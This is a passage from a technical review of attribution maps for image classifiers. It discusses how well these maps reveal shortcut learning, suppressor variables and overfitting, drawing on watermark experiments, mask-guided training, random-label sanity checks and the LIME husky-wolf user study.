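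All of these methods describe the classifier correctly, because it does subtract the wall. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes attributions that describe a particular model from those that describe relationships in the data. The map of f = x₁ − x₂ is faithful to the model and misleads only readers who assume that a highlighted feature must predict the label.

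Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, call this assumption the statistical association property. An attribution method has the property if

non-zero importance for xⱼ ⇒ xⱼ and y are statistically dependent

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) had already based a benchmark on the same definition of importance, and many popular methods did poorly on it. Klaus-Robert Müller, who co-wrote the paper, had helped to develop LRP.

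Haufe and colleagues argue that a method needs this property to be useful for diagnosing models. This requirement seems right for identifying shortcuts but too strict for explaining an accuracy gap, because a suppressor can also cause a gap. If photographs from a new source show animals against a black backdrop, then x₂ = 0 while the lighting still affects the animal, so the score becomes y + d and accuracy falls. A suppressor needs a different remedy from a shortcut, because removing the wall from the training images would leave the network with only x₁ and make it less accurate on the original source.

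Suppressors also complicate the editing tests. Blacking out the wall in the original photographs changes the score to y + d and lowers accuracy, just as erasing a shortcut would. Wilming and colleagues show that, for this reason, pixel flipping, a common test of faithfulness that removes features and measures the drop in performance, rates suppressors as important. Changing the lighting of the whole photograph leaves f the same, because d changes in both measurements. Haufe and colleagues make this point about a nearly identical example. A tester who suspects a suppressor can compare the two edits, or check whether the wall alone predicts the label in the training images.

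Another remedy replaces each weight with the covariance between the feature and the classifier's output. In the example this gives

Cov(x₁, f) = Cov(y + d, y) = 1

Cov(x₂, f) = Cov(d, y) = 0

so the wall gets no importance. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, extend the idea to non-linear models by applying a similar conversion to a local linear approximation, such as LIME's. On a benchmark of artificial images, their method consistently outperformed the others and gave less importance to irrelevant features.

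Martin and Haufe (2026) point out in *cc-Shapley* that testing features one at a time can miss those that predict the label only in combination. Suppose two markers each come in two versions, coded +1 and −1 at random, and the label is their product. Neither marker alone predicts the label, but together they determine it. A map that highlighted both would be correct but would violate the association property, and the covariance method would highlight neither.

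Martin and Haufe's own solution uses causal knowledge. In their example, a patient eats breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes. With ordinary Shapley values, a large breakfast counts as evidence against diabetes, because it could also explain a high reading. Their version gives breakfast no importance, but it needs a causal diagram of the problem, which seems hard to draw for the pixels of a photograph.

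### Watermarks on cats and dogs

The theory shows that a map can highlight an uninformative feature, but not whether this happens often enough to matter. In *Feature salience* (February 2026), Clark, Oliveira and colleagues tested this on 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. They made three versions of the collection, which differed in how many photographs of each class had a translucent, light-coloured watermark with a logo and text. In the class-linked version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had it. In the balanced version, half of each class did, and in the third, none did.

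They trained small convolutional networks on each version, using five random splits of the data and five random starts for each split. These are the average AUCs on held-out images:

| Training images | Tested on class-linked | Tested on balanced | Tested without watermarks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Class-linked | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
| Balanced | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| Without watermarks | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

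The first row shows shortcut learning. The networks did better than any others when the watermark predicted the class, and much worse when it did not. But they relied on the watermark only partly. A rule based only on the watermark would have scored 0.80 on the class-linked images, and the networks still reached 0.863 on images without a watermark.

Clark and colleagues then made two copies of every test photograph, one with the watermark and one without, and computed maps with five methods. These were integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP (a fast, gradient-based approximation of SHAP), two versions of LRP, and deconvolution, an early method that passes only positive signals back from the output. One version of LRP used the epsilon rule. The other used the alpha-beta rule, which treats positive and negative contributions separately. For each map they computed

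RIW = (mean absolute attribution in the watermarked area) / (mean absolute attribution in the whole image)

where RIW stands for relative importance on the watermark. A value of 1 means that the area is no brighter than average. The table gives the mean for cats with the watermark. Dogs had slightly lower values in the same order.

| Method | Class-linked training | Balanced training | Training without watermarks |
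| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| LRP, epsilon | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| LRP, alpha-beta | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |

Without the watermark, the same area of the same photographs scored between 0.99 and 1.24. So the watermark roughly doubled the area's brightness in most methods' maps, whether or not the network had learned to use it.

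The watermark was brightest in the maps of networks trained without watermarks. If the maps mainly showed which features predicted the class, it should have been much brighter for the class-linked networks than for the others. If suppression were the main cause, it should have been brighter for the balanced networks, for which learning to subtract the watermark would have been useful, than for those trained without one. Across the three kinds of training, the presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in RIW, depending on the method. Among the class-linked and balanced networks, the kind of training explained only 2% to 3% of the variation. Putting the watermark in a different place in each image gave similar results.

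For comparison, Clark and colleagues ran an edge detector, which uses no network. It replaces each pixel with the sum of its four neighbours minus four times the pixel itself, so it responds to sudden changes in brightness. Its RIW for the watermarked cats was 1.79, within the range of the attribution methods. In an earlier benchmark, *XAI-TRIS* (Clark et al., 2024), popular methods often failed to do significantly better than edge detectors or random maps at finding the features that determined the label.

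Image classifiers use edges, and a blank patch of sky usually gives them little information, so a faithful map should often be bright along edges. The maps' resemblance to the output of an edge detector is therefore weaker evidence against them than it seems. The more serious problem is that the map of a network that relied on the watermark looked so similar to the map of one that didn't.

### Inverted colours and changes in lightness

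A light watermark has both sharp edges and high pixel values. To separate the two, Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with the colour coding inverted, so that 0 meant the lightest value and 1 the darkest. The pictures contained the same information and had equally sharp edges, and the newly trained networks had almost the same AUCs. But with Gradient SHAP and the epsilon rule, adding the watermark now lowered the importance assigned to that area, even for networks that relied on it. Integrated gradients did the same for the class-linked and balanced networks. Only deconvolution and the alpha-beta rule still gave the watermark extra importance.

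This reversal follows from the formulas. Suppose a network gives each pixel a weight of 1, and a watermark pixel has the value 0.9 while the surrounding pixels have the value 0.3. Multiplying weight by input makes the watermark pixel three times as important as a surrounding pixel. After inversion, the values are 0.1 and 0.7. A network with a weight of −1 and a constant of 1 per pixel computes the same score, but the watermark pixel is now one seventh as important as a surrounding pixel.

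In effect, the inversion changed the baseline from black to white. If the user had kept a black baseline, which has the value 1 in the new coding, the watermark pixel's attribution would still have been −1 × (0.1 − 1) = 0.9. The result is good evidence that these maps depend on an arbitrary choice of baseline, but weaker evidence that they fail to reflect the network. Averaging over many baselines, as DeGrave and colleagues did with their radiographs, should reduce this dependence.

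In the second study, Clark and colleagues used 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles and changed the lightness of whole images. In the class-linked version, half of the animal images were darker than normal and half of the vehicle images were lighter. Networks trained on these images had an AUC of 0.968 on similar images and 0.643 when dark and light images were equally common in both classes. The researchers divided each image into hue, lightness and saturation, and measured how much of the attribution went to lightness.

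For the class-linked networks, dark images were as informative as light ones, so both should have raised the importance of lightness. With four of the five methods, light images raised it and dark images lowered it, regardless of training. Multiplying by the input would again produce this pattern. Only deconvolution gave lightness more importance in both dark and light images when the network had learned the link, and it showed no noticeable difference when the network hadn't. But deconvolution had barely distinguished class-linked from balanced training on the watermarked cats, so this result is weak support for using it.

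### What the comparison leaves out

The 2% to 3% figure understates how much the maps reflected the learned shortcut, because it pools images with and without watermarks, and the watermark itself causes most of the variation in that pool. On the watermarked images alone, the reported means and standard errors imply that class-linked training raised RIW by about 0.7 to 1 standard deviation for every method except deconvolution, whose result differed between cats and dogs. That increase corresponds to roughly 10% to 20% of the variation in RIW on those images.

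All five methods gave the watermark more importance after class-linked training than after balanced training, for both cats and dogs. But this difference is of limited help to someone with a single map. If RIW is roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen watermarked image from the class-linked group would have a brighter watermark in its map than one from the balanced group about 70% to 75% of the time. This estimate is probably optimistic, because Clark and colleagues averaged each image's score over five networks before computing the standard errors, and an auditor usually has only one.

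The bright watermarks in the third column of the RIW table may not be errors. Networks trained without watermarks had an AUC of 0.898 on clean images, 0.871 on balanced ones and 0.847 when most of the watermarks were on dogs. The unfamiliar watermark evidently changed their scores, probably by making them score dogs more like cats. A faithful map should highlight something that changes the score. Networks trained on balanced images had learned to classify images despite the watermark, and their AUC barely fell.

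The class-linked networks' answers depended most on the watermark, yet it was oddly dimmer in their maps than in those of networks trained without watermarks. Taking absolute values may be part of the reason. Suppose the watermark contributes +5 through some pixels and −5 through others in one network, and +2 through each of two pixels in another. The absolute totals are 10 and 4, but the net effects on the score are 0 and 4. Clark and colleagues took absolute values to measure general importance without favouring either class. This discards the direction of the effect, even though a shortcut should push in a consistent direction, here towards "dog".

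This explanation has a precedent. An earlier study had reported that integrated-gradients maps of handwritten digits hardly changed when random weights replaced the trained ones. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about: Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, traced this to taking absolute values of the attributions and to the black background, which always gets zero attribution with a black baseline. The rank correlation between the two sets of maps was nearly 1 with absolute values but fell to 0 when they kept the signs. With absolute values and only the non-black pixels, it was about 0.4. They got the same correlation by multiplying one image by two different sets of random numbers, so the remaining correlation came from the image, not the networks.

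Adding up the signed contributions inside the watermark might therefore separate Clark's networks better than RIW does. But nobody seems to have tried this on them, and the difference between an 80:20 and a 50:50 watermark is much subtler than that between trained and random weights.

Comparing the suspect network with a reference network, as OSCAR does, should also help, but the result depends on the reference. The class-linked network's watermark looks slightly too bright compared with a balanced reference, which is the right warning, but too dim compared with a reference trained on clean photographs, which an auditor might well consider the natural choice.

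The easiest way to tell whether a network learned to use the watermark is to change the test images, which requires no attribution map. Spreading the watermarks evenly over cats and dogs lowered the AUC by 13 points for the class-linked networks and by 0.1 points for the balanced networks. Clark and colleagues could also have used two copies of every test photograph to measure the watermark's effect on each network's score directly.

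### The case for LRP

The developers of LRP do not appear to have published a direct reply, but some of their other work bears on the dispute. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) criticized the same kind of random-weights test that Sundararajan and Taly had examined. They argued that a map of pure noise would do very well on it, because the test rewards any map that changes when the weights do.

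They also gave a reason why good maps should stay partly the same under the test. A network can be written as g(φ(x)), where φ is the lower layers and g is the upper ones. If φ doesn't respond to a pixel, the output can't respond to it whatever g is, so a faithful map must mark that pixel as irrelevant. In one of their photographs, the smooth surface of a lake stayed irrelevant after they randomised the upper layers. Clark's networks did not share lower layers, so the argument doesn't apply to them exactly. But if networks trained on the same animals learn similar edge detectors, their maps will have much in common whether or not the networks use the watermark.

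Binder and colleagues found that several versions of LRP clearly outperformed plain gradients and integrated gradients in occlusion tests, which blurred the regions each map marked as important. This is evidence that LRP finds regions that affect the output, but not that those regions predict the label, since blurring a suppressor would also change the output.

Researchers also disagree about settings. Anders and colleagues say LRP performs well if people use it to its full potential, and *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues, 2023) proposes a search for better settings. Clark and colleagues deliberately used the defaults. They argue that tuning a method to highlight features people have already marked is impossible in most real audits and would bias the method against unexpected artefacts. Their settings for the alpha-beta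 rule were also the ones Lapuschkin and colleagues had used on ImageNet networks, so poor settings are not a very convincing explanation for that rule's result.

*Horses, airplanes, and the question of what explainable AI actually explains*, an article published before Clark's study by the Berlin research institute BIFOLD, where several of LRP's developers work, presented the horse tag as a success for the method. The article cites the edits as well as the map, and Clark's objection does not apply to the edits. Salience alone also cannot explain why the tag was bright for the Fisher model but not for the deep network on the same photograph, although the two models differed in much more than what they had learned about tags.

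The objection is stronger where the maps are most of the evidence. Dhont and colleagues saw printed text highlighted on COVID-19 radiographs, and Harkness's maps highlighted wires and annotations. These are bright, sharp-edged objects that might have stood out whatever the networks had learned. A map that highlights whatever stands out can also make a bad network look sound. Clark and colleagues point out that brain lesions and cancerous cells often stand out from surrounding tissue, so a map might highlight a lesion even when the network had relied on a faint scanner pattern.

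## Comparing maps between models that generalise well and badly

If attribution maps can diagnose an accuracy gap, networks with large gaps should have recognisably different maps from networks with small ones. Researchers can test this without knowing whether any single map is correct. They train many networks that generalise to different degrees, score their maps, and check whether the scores correlate with accuracy. The result may depend on the cause of the gap, since maps can highlight an artefact shared by many images but may not reveal memorised detail.

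### Three tasks with a reversed correlation

Viviano and colleagues built three tasks in which a misleading feature appears with one class in the training images and mostly or always with the other class in the validation and test images. The simplest task uses artificial pictures that contain one or two crosses in any position. In the training pictures, a small box always sits in the bottom right corner if there are two crosses and in the bottom left corner if there is one. The corners are swapped in the test pictures.

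The second task is to detect an enlarged heart in radiographs from the NIH and from PadChest, a Spanish collection. PadChest supplied 90% of the positive training images, and the NIH supplied 90% of the positive test images. The third task is to detect pneumonia in radiographs taken either front to back or back to front, with 90% of the positive training images from one view and 90% of the positive test images from the other. Both radiograph tasks also have a version in which the label is not correlated with the hospital or view. In the heart task, a rule based only on the hospital would have an AUC of 0.90 on the training images and 0.10 on the reversed test images.

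Each task has masks that mark where the evidence should be. For the crosses, the mask covers the crosses, and for pneumonia it is a set of boxes around the disease. For the heart task, it is only a circle that leaves out the edges of the image, where the two hospitals' radiographs differ, so a map can overlap with the mask without highlighting anything near the heart. To score a map, Viviano and colleagues selected its brightest pixels, as many as the mask contains, and computed the IoU between those pixels and the mask. If the mask covers a share p of the image, a random map scores about p/(2 − p), or about 0.05 when the mask covers a tenth of the image.

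### Penalties for using the background

All the networks were ResNet-18s, with ten random starts for each kind of training. Besides ordinary training, there were five kinds that used the masks. GradMask adds this penalty to the training objective:

λ × ‖(1 − m) ⊙ ∂|s₀ − s₁|/∂x‖₂

Here s₀ and s₁ are the scores of the two classes, and m is 1 inside the mask and 0 outside. The penalty is large when pixels outside the mask affect the difference between the scores. RR-ClArC applies the same kind of penalty to a direction in the activations. An older penalty, Right for the Right Reasons (RRR), squares the slope of log p₀ + log p₁ outside the mask, where p₀ and p₁ are the predicted probabilities. With two classes, that slope is p₀ − p₁ times the slope of the score difference, so the penalty is zero on images where the network gives both classes equal probability.

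ActDiff, which Viviano and colleagues introduced, leaves the gradients alone:

λ × ‖h(x) − h(x̃)‖₂

x̃ is a copy of the image with the pixels outside the mask shuffled, and h is the list of numbers that a late layer computes. The network sees the whole image but pays for representing it differently from the shuffled copy. Shuffling destroys the shapes in the background without changing its overall brightness. The adversarial version has a second network guess from h whether the image was a shuffled copy, and trains the classifier to defeat it. Masked training is the crudest: the network learns from shuffled copies only and then faces whole images in the test.

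### What happened to accuracy and to the maps

On the crosses, test AUC rose with IoU across all the networks, as users of the maps would hope. Ordinary networks learned the box and had a test AUC of 0. ActDiff and adversarial training solved the task, while GradMask and RRR avoided the box but trained unstably and fell short. Masked training was an exception to the trend, because its networks generalised well although their maps still marked the box. Their training images never contained an intact box, so perhaps the filters they learned for crosses also responded to its edges.

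The radiographs gave a less tidy result. The IoU figures below are for integrated gradients.

| Training | Hospital task, AUC | Hospital task, IoU | View task, AUC | View task, IoU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, no correlation | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Masked | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
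| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

In the view task, ActDiff raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68, while the IoU fell from 0.05 to 0.02. The IoU also fell for gradient maps (0.10 to 0.08) and occlusion maps (0.08 to 0.04), though one sentence in the paper describes a small increase. In the hospital task, ActDiff networks had by far the highest IoU, 0.58, and an AUC of 0.73. Ordinary networks trained without the correlation had a lower IoU, 0.42, but a higher AUC, 0.93, so someone choosing between the two by their maps would have picked the worse classifier.

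Viviano and colleagues found no relation between IoU and AUC across individual networks in either radiograph task. They also averaged the maps separately for correctly and incorrectly classified images. The two averages looked clearly different for the crosses but showed no obvious difference for the radiographs.

The maps do better in the comparison closest to an ordinary diagnosis. With ordinary training, adding the correlation lowered AUC and IoU in both tasks, for all three kinds of map. The average maps also shifted towards the shoulders in the hospital task and towards the shoulders and abdomen in the view task, which would have been a sensible lead for someone looking for a shortcut. Some of the drop in IoU may come from the test images, because the two versions of each task draw their positive images from different mixtures of hospitals or views.

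Viviano and colleagues count GradMask's score of 0.49 in the view task as no better than guessing, even though its gradient maps had the highest IoU there (0.17). But ordinary training scored 0.20, so GradMask removed much of the harm that the view did. If the maps were informative, we would expect IoU to rise with that improvement. Every IoU in the view task is also low, so when IoU falls from 0.05 to 0.02, both maps mostly miss the boxes.

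ActDiff's penalty had a weight, λ, of 1.6 in the main experiment, but a wider search reported in an appendix settled on about 10⁻¹² and reached an AUC of 0.71. Viviano and colleagues suspect that the penalty is powerful even at tiny values of λ because the pneumonia masks are small. But a penalty multiplied by a trillionth seems unlikely to affect training at all, so something else that came with ActDiff probably helped. Its learning rate was several hundred times lower than that of ordinary training, and running shuffled copies through the network may change the averages that the normalisation layers store. The maps failed to reflect a large improvement, whatever caused it, but the experiment is weaker evidence about what happens when a network learns to ignore the background.

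The gain also depended on choosing settings with validation images that had the reversed correlation. When the validation images had the same correlation as the training images, as in most real projects, ActDiff scored 0.33 on the view task and ordinary training scored 0.37.

### Why accuracy and IoU can come apart

A shortcut may not be confined to one region of the image. The direction of the X-rays, for example, changes the apparent size of the heart, the position of the shoulders and the look of the whole chest. A network can therefore stop relying on that direction without its maps moving towards the disease.

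A shortcut can also lie inside the mask, where none of the penalties discourages it. The networks that Dhont and colleagues trained on lungs alone still had a large performance gap on Spanish radiographs, so a scanner's contrast inside the lungs may be a sufficient cue. Viviano and colleagues add that filters learned inside the mask can respond at test time to similar patterns outside it.

The third reason is that IoU with an expert's mask measures agreement with the expert, which can differ from accuracy on new data. Suppose o is a cloudy patch inside the expert's box, t is a scanner texture, also inside the box, that matches the label only in the training data, and k is a change in the diaphragm, outside the box, that goes with the disease at every hospital. The network f = o + 3t has all its attribution inside the box and a new-source accuracy of 50%. The network f = o + 3k has three quarters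 of its attribution outside the box and a new-source accuracy of 100%. Both maps are faithful, so IoU's failure to follow AUC does not show that the maps were unfaithful. It is, however, a reason not to approve a classifier on the grounds that its maps fall on the right organ.

Viviano and colleagues limit their doubts about saliency maps to small medical datasets with large distribution shifts. In the Hide and Seek experiments, attribution to real concepts did fall as accuracy fell, but the planted blocks in those experiments are more like the crosses than the radiographs.

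Later work on training with masks has reported better results for accuracy. *From Attribution to Action* (2025) reports that guiding a classifier's maps towards masks improved prediction on four collections of photographs. One control replaced the masks with the brightness of each pixel, which does not indicate where the object is, and this also gave better results than training without guidance. Masks that the method learned for the task worked better still. Part of the benefit therefore seems to come from constraining the maps at all, so a gain in accuracy after such training is poor evidence that the network had been relying on the wrong parts of the image.

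### Better localisation without better faithfulness

Viviano and colleagues measured where the maps fell but not whether the marked pixels affected the output. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*. They trained ResNet-50s to tell three types of brain tumour apart on 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients, keeping each patient's slices together when they split the data. They trained some networks normally and others with an added penalty called Contrastive Grad-CAM Consistency (CGC), which uses no masks. The penalty is lower when the map of a flipped or cropped image matches the flipped or cropped map of the original, and matches it better than the maps of other images do.

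Two of the measures concern localisation. One is how often the map's brightest pixel lies in the tumour, and the other is the share of the map's total attribution that lies there. The other three concern faithfulness. Insertion restores pixels to a baseline image, starting with the brightest in the map, and averages the probability of the class over the steps. Deletion removes pixels in the same order, so a low average is good. IROF removes whole regions, and a high score is good.

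| Measure | Ordinary training | With CGC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 93.6% | 94.9% |
| Brightest pixel in tumour | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Share of map in tumour | 11.2% | 18.0% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| IROF (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Localisation improved for every tumour type, but one faithfulness measure improved, one got worse and one stayed the same. Akter and colleagues conclude that studies should report localisation and faithfulness separately.

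The mixed result may be weaker evidence about the maps than it seems. Insertion and deletion both rose by 0.05, which would also happen if a network gave the correct class a probability 0.05 higher at every step, with the pixels in the same order. Both measures depend on the networks as well as the maps. The differences are also no larger than the variation between splits of the data, and the study used one dataset, one type of network and one random seed.

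Both kinds of network classified more than 94% of pituitary tumours correctly, yet the brightest Grad-CAM pixel lay in the tumour in only 7% of images with ordinary training and 13% with CGC. This appears to be the dataset in which Wallis and Buvat identified tumour types after removing the tumour from the images, so the networks may have used something else, such as the position of the slice. Grad-CAM may instead be too coarse to locate a small tumour, and localisation scores cannot distinguish between these explanations.

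Low scores are common on brain scans. In *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI* (2026), tumours took up 1.6% of the image on average, and the best combination of network and attribution method placed the map's brightest pixel inside the tumour 25.5% of the time. For Grad-CAM and its relatives, the share of the map inside the tumour ranged from 0.25 to 6.2 times what chance would give, so even the highest result left about nine tenths of the map outside the tumour.

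### Networks that memorised random labels

All these gaps came from shared features. The extreme case of ordinary overfitting is a network trained on random labels, like those of Zhang and colleagues, because it can only memorise. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used such networks to test attribution methods in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They shuffled the labels of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and trained networks on them to more than 95% training accuracy. Test accuracy stayed at the level of guessing. They then computed maps of the same test images for these networks and for networks trained on the true labels.

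Gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. Guided backpropagation maps also changed, but they still gave positive relevance to most of the digit. Many signs flipped in the integrated gradients and gradient-times-input maps, but the digit remained plainly visible. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake such a map for one from a sound network. The black background partly explains why the digit remained visible, as it did in Sundararajan and Taly's test with random weights.

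A map that shows the digit may still be correct, though. The digit is the only thing in the picture, so a network that memorises the picture has to recognise it by its strokes. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, made this objection to the companion test with random weights. They put two small photographs in each image and let only one of them determine the label. Maps from a trained network then highlighted the relevant photograph, while maps from an untrained network highlighted both. This held even for guided backpropagation, which had failed the original test. The maps could therefore show a difference in learning when the image contained more than one thing to highlight.

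A memorising network's maps may also look normal because its layers still respond to the digits or objects in an image. In *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026) trained networks on labels shuffled to varying degrees and found that the layers still held enough information to predict the true labels much better than the networks did. A faithful map may well be bright on the digit or object in that case, and the problem would be how the network combines the layers' responses.

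Reviews of attribution methods have since adopted the shuffled-label test. *Unifying VXAI* (2025) lists it as a measure of fidelity because explanations should highlight meaningful structure instead of artefacts of memorisation. That reason seems wrong, since a faithful map of a memorising network should show what it memorised. The review also describes a version that shuffles only some labels, which is closer to the overfitting that developers encounter. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the test necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass it and still be uninformative. A method passes if its maps differ between two very different networks, but a developer who has only an overfitted network has no maps from a sound one to compare against.

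### Maps that narrow as the gap grows

In *The Overfocusing Bias of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Bertoin, Sanchez and colleagues (2024) describe a sign of poor generalisation that would not require comparison with a second network. They trained VGG11, a convolutional network, on the roughly 10,000 photographs in Imagenette, which has ten classes, and followed its Grad-CAM maps through training. Early on, when the same-source gap was small, the maps covered whole objects. As the gap grew, the maps shrank to small details.

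A single training run is thin evidence for a link, because almost anything that changes steadily during training will correlate with the gap. Bertoin and colleagues therefore tried to widen the maps and see whether the gap shrank. Their method, SGDrop, scores the activations z of a late layer by

A = ReLU(∂s/∂z ⊙ z)

and sets the top 1% to zero during training, so that the network has to classify the image without its favourite evidence. They measured the width of a map as the share of pixels above half its maximum.

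On ImageNet, this share was 0.01 for an ordinary VGG16, 0.02 with dropout (which switches off units at random) and 0.14 with SGDrop. Without data augmentation, their test accuracies were 39.5%, 47.4% and 58.8% respectively. On Imagenette, SGDrop raised VGG16's accuracy from 67.2% to 81.0%, ConvNeXt's from 55.1% to 67.4% and ResNet50's from 75.0% to 77.5%. SGDrop gave no significant gain for ResNet50 on ImageNet, and did no better than dropout on CIFAR-10.

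VGG16's maps widened as its accuracy improved, but SGDrop widens maps almost by design, because it removes the brightest activations until the network learns to use others. Accuracy may have improved because the network had more features to use, with the wider map as a by-product. Dropout raised ImageNet accuracy by nearly eight points while the share of the map counted as bright rose by only 0.01, so width is a poor measure of how much a network has improved. A single very bright spot also distorts the measure, because it raises the maximum and makes the rest of the map count as dark.

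A narrow map also would not identify the cause of a gap between training and test performance. A network that relies on a copyright tag and one that recognises a bird by its beak both have narrow maps, while a network that relies on water has a wide one. Bertoin and colleagues saw less narrowing in a vision transformer, a type of network that compares patches of the image with one another, so this sign may not apply to many current classifiers.

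### How much maps differ between equally good networks

Any comparison between the maps of a good network and a bad one needs to allow for how much the maps of two good networks differ. Ye and Farnia (2024), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, trained two ResNet50s, each on a separate set of 500,000 ImageNet images. The two networks should therefore generalise about equally well. The table compares their maps of the same test images by structural similarity and by the IoU of the 500 brightest pixels.

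| Method | Structural similarity | IoU of brightest pixels | IoU after smoothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 0.163 | 0.061 | 0.122 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.270 | 0.085 | 0.163 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.872 | 0.110 | 0.158 |

An IoU of 0.061 means that the two networks' maps shared roughly 57 of their 500 brightest pixels. Even the Grad-CAM maps, which look alike because they consist of large smooth blobs, shared only about 100. A difference this large between a suspect network and a reference network therefore doesn't show that either has a problem.

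The two ImageNet networks' gradient and integrated-gradients maps were even less alike than the maps, on untagged images, of networks that did and did not use the planted tag. The datasets are too different for a direct comparison, but this result makes it more likely that the tag left little visible trace in the maps for untagged images.

SmoothGrad-style smoothing made the two networks' maps more alike. Ye and Farnia prove that it also moves each map further from the network's unsmoothed one. They point out that for debugging an error, staying close to the unsmoothed map matters more than similarity between networks, because sensitivity to one network's peculiarities could reveal a fault in it.

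In *On the Generalization of Gradient-Based Neural Network Interpretations*, Choi and Farnia split datasets into two to sixteen separate parts and trained a network on each. As the parts got smaller, disagreement between the networks' maps of test images grew faster than disagreement between their predictions. A developer might therefore test for overfitting by training networks on separate halves of the data and treating disagreement between their maps as an early warning. Nobody appears to have shown that this would reveal more than comparing test accuracies.

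Choi and Farnia conclude that reliable maps need more training data than accurate predictions do. They argue this mathematically by comparing an upper limit on map error with an older upper limit on prediction error, but a higher limit does not prove a larger error. In their experiments, pairs of networks that started from weights pretrained on ImageNet had almost identical Grad-CAM maps. The extra data from pretraining may explain this, but if both networks in a pair started from the same weights, that alone could make their maps agree.

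### Why memorised noise may have no common region

A linear example shows how a large gap can leave nothing for a map to find. Take n training images of pure noise, each with d pixels that vary independently around zero with a variance of 1, and give each image xᵢ a random label yᵢ of +1 or −1. Let the classifier answer with the sign of w · x, where

w = (1/d) × Σ yᵢxᵢ

On a training image, yᵢ(w · xᵢ) is about 1, because the sum includes the image itself. The other images add a random error of about √(n/d). With 1,000 images of 224 × 224 pixels, that error is about 0.14, so the classifier gets every training image right. The sum doesn't include a new image, so only the error remains and accuracy is 50%.

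This classifier's accuracy is 50 points lower on test images from the same source than on training images, and multiplying each pixel's weight by its value gives that pixel's exact contribution to the score. But on a training image, any quarter of the picture contributes about a quarter of the score, and averaging the maps over the whole training set also shows no bright region. On new images, the contributions are random, with no pattern shared between images.

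A network may memorise one real photograph by a twig and another by a reflection in a window. An attribution map might mark the twig correctly, but no other training image contains it, so a reader sees no repetition, SpRAy finds no cluster, and erasing the twig changes only one answer. The test images, where the network makes its mistakes, don't contain the twig either. A copyright tag is easier to diagnose because it appears in a fifth of the horse images.

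Overfitting can still affect the size of the attributions. *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks, describes how an attacker can use the variance of a gradient map to help tell whether an image was in the training set, because the variance depends on how far the image lies from the network's decision boundary. Integrated gradients and LRP generally reveal less. *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (2019) found that such attacks work better on overfitted models. A developer could in principle use the same variance to detect overfitting, but it doesn't show which part of an image is involved, and anyone with both the training and test images can measure the gap directly by comparing accuracies.

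## What people conclude from the maps

Most of the tests so far used a program to score the maps. In practice, a person looks at a few maps and decides whether the network relies on an artefact, and that judgement can be wrong even when the maps are right.

### Huskies, wolves and snow

The best-known experiment with readers is in the 2016 paper that introduced LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. The researchers showed ten of its predictions, eight of them correct, to 27 graduate students who had taken a graduate course in machine learning. The two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier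 to work in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They answered again after seeing the same photographs with LIME explanations.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but every student saw the explanations second, so some of it may come from looking again and answering the same questions twice. The students also never judged a classifier that worked properly, so the explanations might have lowered their trust in one of those too. Snow is easier to recognise than an artefact such as a scanner's contrast, because it covers a large area, has a one-word name and is clearly not part of a wolf. Twelve students thought of it before they saw any explanations.

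A second experiment in the paper is closer to diagnosing an accuracy gap, although it used text. The classifier that relied on the word "Posting" scored 94.0% on same-source newsgroup posts but 57.3% on web pages about atheism and Christianity. The researchers had removed many words that would not generalise for a second classifier, which scored 88.6% and 69.0% respectively. Workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, compared explanations from the two classifiers side by side. Most chose the one that did better on the web pages, while a developer going by same-source accuracy would have chosen the other. Comparing two classifiers is probably easier than judging one alone. Text also helps, because a highlighted word needs less interpretation than a highlighted patch of an image.

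### A mock quality check

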